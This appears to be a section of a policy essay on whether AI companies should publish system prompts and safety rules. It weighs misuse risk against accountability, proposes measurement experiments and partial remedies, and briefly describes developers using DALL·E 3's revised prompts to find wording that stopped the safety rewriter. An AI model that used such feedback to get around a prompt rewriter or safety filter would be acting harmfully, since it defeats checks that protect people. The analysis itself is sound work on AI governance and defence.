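No public study appears to have measured misuse before and after a company published its prompts. Neumann and colleagues, who surveyed users about system prompts, list the risk of people circumventing safety mechanisms among the legitimate reasons for secrecy. That gives a reason to expect misuse but doesn't measure it. The lack of evidence doesn't show that publication is harmless, and companies hold most of the records that could show whether it is.

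Anthropic has published its chat prompts for more than two years, which suggests that it has not found the drawbacks too serious. But Anthropic chooses what to publish and may leave out the riskiest parts. Leaked prompts also circulate widely. Official publication gives an attacker little extra help if those leaks are accurate, but more if they are unreliable.

There is some evidence that disclosure helps people defeat a rewriter. Developers used DALL·E 3's revised prompts to find a wording that stopped the rewriting. They only wanted the picture they had asked for, but the same feedback could help someone keep a forbidden name in the prompt.

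Reading a model's instructions is of limited use because models don't always follow them. In *Prompt Governance?*, Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026) reviewed 287 papers and found contradictory claims about what such instructions achieve. One of those papers describes users as "essentially operating blind" about how a model will behave, even when they can read the text. An attacker who has read a safety rule knows what the company wants to prevent, but must still experiment to find out what the model allows.

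A company could measure the effect of publication by publishing half of its safety instructions and comparing how often users get around each half. Suppose that over the next three months, the success rate of such attempts rises from 4% to 5% for the published half and from 4% to 4.8% for the unpublished half. Publication then probably accounts for only 0.2 points of the increase. A safer test, which releases nothing to the public, would give the instructions to a random half of a group of hired testers and compare their success rate with that of the others. Outside evaluators who already work inside AI companies could run this test.

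### Partial remedies

A company doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four partial remedies divide the benefits and risks in different ways:

| Remedy | Use to ordinary users | Use to auditors | Use to someone planning misuse | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose without wording | Tells them what they may need to override | Gives them a prediction to test | Little more than they could guess | Representation and safety |
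| Delayed publication | Explains old results but not today's | Lets them check outputs they have saved | Little, if the rule has changed by then | Safety rules that change often |
| Access for auditors only | Indirect, through published findings | Shows them the text itself | None unless it leaks | Sensitive safety rules and trade secrets |
| Notice with each request | Lets them undo an unwanted change | Shows them when the rule acts | Quick feedback on every attempt | Quality, representation and commercial steering |

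*Disclosing the purpose* follows the practice of banks, which tell borrowers which factors they consider but not how much weight each one has. Cofone and Strandburg point out that this often gives people enough information to hold a decision-maker to account without showing them how to game the decision. An image company might state, "If you don't specify a person's ethnicity, we may add one. If you do, we keep it." Auditors could test both of those sentences, but they couldn't test a vague statement such as "we may adjust prompts to improve your experience."

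*Delayed publication* works best when a rule changes quickly. xAI edited Grok's published prompt several times in one week of July 2025, so text released a month late would have been out of date. If a rule stays the same for a year, a month's delay protects it for only a month. Delay can also mislead honest users, such as applicants who rely on last year's minimum score. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) analyses people who respond to a weighted average of past rules because they can't see the current one. Hiding the current rule can multiply the worst-case number of mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weighting. A γ of 0.9 gives a factor of ten. This is a theoretical limit, and ordinary cases may be much milder.

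*Access for auditors* keeps the wording from the public but depends on the auditors' independence and security. Reid's warning about leaks applies to auditors too, though a few evaluators reading text on the company's computers pose less risk than several competitors with copies of a database. Users also have to wait for the auditors to review the rule that affects them.

*Notices with each request* help users most directly. Without one, an outsider might need hundreds of pictures to detect that a rewriter was adding smiles, while a notice that showed the added word would reveal it in a single request. This is useful when the rewriter adds smiles or promotes laptops, but risky when it removes dangerous details. For safety changes, a company could tell the user that it altered the request without showing the change. This would still help an attacker a little, but it would let an honest user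 know why the picture is wrong.

People who use autocomplete seem to want something similar. Jhaver interviewed 20 regular search engine users for *Users' Perspectives on Content Moderation of Web Search Autocomplete Suggestions* (2026). They broadly accepted that search engines should remove clearly inappropriate suggestions, but wanted to see the source of each suggestion, hear what happened when they reported one, and set their own word filters. A company could provide most of this without publishing its filters.

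A company can also redesign the system so that it relies less on secrecy. In *Reducing Misinformation in Query Autocompletions*, Hiemstra (2020) generated suggestions from the text of links on web pages instead of from past searches, which are easy to fake. Once people had typed two words, the link-based system ranked the right suggestion higher, with an average score of 0.415 compared with 0.354 (a suggestion scores 1 if it comes first, 0.5 if it comes second, and so on). After three letters the link-based system did worse, at 0.066 compared with 0.135, and Hiemstra notes that people can manipulate links too.

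For image generators, the equivalent is to check the finished picture as well as the prompt, as OpenAI does in ChatGPT. An attacker who learned exactly how the rewriter replaces names would still have to get the picture past a second model. The company could publish more about the rewriter at less risk if the second check is good enough to work without the rewriter.
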